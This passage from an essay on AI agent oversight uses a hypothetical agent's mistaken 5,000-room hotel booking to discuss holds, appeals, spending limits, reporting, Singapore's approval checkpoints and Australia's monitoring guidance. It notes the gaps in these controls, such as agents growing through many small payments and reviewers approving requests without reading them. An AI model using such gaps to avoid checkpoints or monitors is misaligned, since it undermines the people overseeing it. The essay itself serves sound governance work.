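A public authority is needed when most of the possible harm would fall on outsiders, when the flagged activity involves several deployers, or when the deployer is reviewing its own agents and answers to nobody else. The authority can't review every flag within an hour, so the deployer would normally impose the first hold and pass the case on. An existing regulator could take this role for a market or a power grid, but it is less clear who would take it for 6,500 hotel rooms.

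The other party to a transaction can sometimes act sooner than any of them. Shavit and colleagues point out that the airline in their example of an unwanted plane ticket to Japan could have required a person's consent before selling it. The hotel chain could do the same for any booking of more than 500 rooms. When several parties could have prevented a loss, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so the record should name whoever made the decision.

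The user needs a way to appeal to someone other than the person who imposed the hold. A colleague at the software firm could hear urgent appeals, because an answer on Monday would be too late to save the rooms. An outside arbitrator or a court could later decide whether the firm owes compensation. This outside review matters most when the deployer competes with its customer, as the software firm would if it also sold tours.

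### Release, restriction and reporting

The firm can choose a response between full approval and a block. If the tour operator really has 6,500 customers, the firm could release the $300,000 payment and let the agent spend up to $1.5 million in any 24 hours until Sunday night, when the old limit would return. An expiry date matters because people rarely remember to lower a limit they raised for one busy weekend.

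If the company has only 650 customers, the firm should refuse the payment, cancel what it can of the 5,000 rooms, and require a person's approval for large group bookings until it has fixed the fault. It should also check whether its other customers' agents are adding extra zeros.

The user should hear the result and the reasons for it, unless the review finds signs of a crime or a hijacked account. The hotels should hear too, because they have been turning away other guests. If a regulator oversees the deployer, it mainly needs summary figures, such as how many flags led to a hold, how long the holds lasted and how often the review changed something.

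### Official guidance on checkpoints and monitoring

Two governments have published guidance that covers parts of this procedure. Singapore announced its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists limits on agents' powers and checkpoints for human approval among the framework's main elements. IMDA, the government agency that developed the framework, gives high-stakes and irreversible actions as examples of actions that should require approval.

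Payments are often irreversible, so a strict reading would require the tour operator to approve every hotel deposit. If the agent paid 300 deposits a day, the manager would soon be approving them without reading. A summary by LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells AI evaluation tools, indicates that the framework accounts for this by recommending that the level of approval match the risk. Its triggers for approval include unusual behaviour and user-defined thresholds. These thresholds are close to an influence flag, though the user chooses the number.

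The Australian Government puts more weight on monitoring agents as they run. The addendum on agents in its technical standard for government agencies requires continuous monitoring and suggests alerts for high processor or token use, which would serve as a rough compute threshold. It also says agencies should set up a "control tower", a central system that shows which agents are running, what they cost and what risks they pose. This would help an agency add up activity across its agents.

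The two approaches complement each other. A checkpoint can stop the $300,000 payment, but it won't catch an agent that grows through thousands of small ones. Monitoring can detect that growth, but an alert alone doesn't pause the agent's actions.

Singapore also wants organisations to audit their human oversight regularly. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that IMDA suggests looking at how often people override the agent. This rate is hard to interpret by itself, because a reviewer who rejects 3 per cent of requests may be overseeing an excellent agent or may have stopped reading them. An auditor could tell which by planting a few dangerous requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many the reviewer stops.
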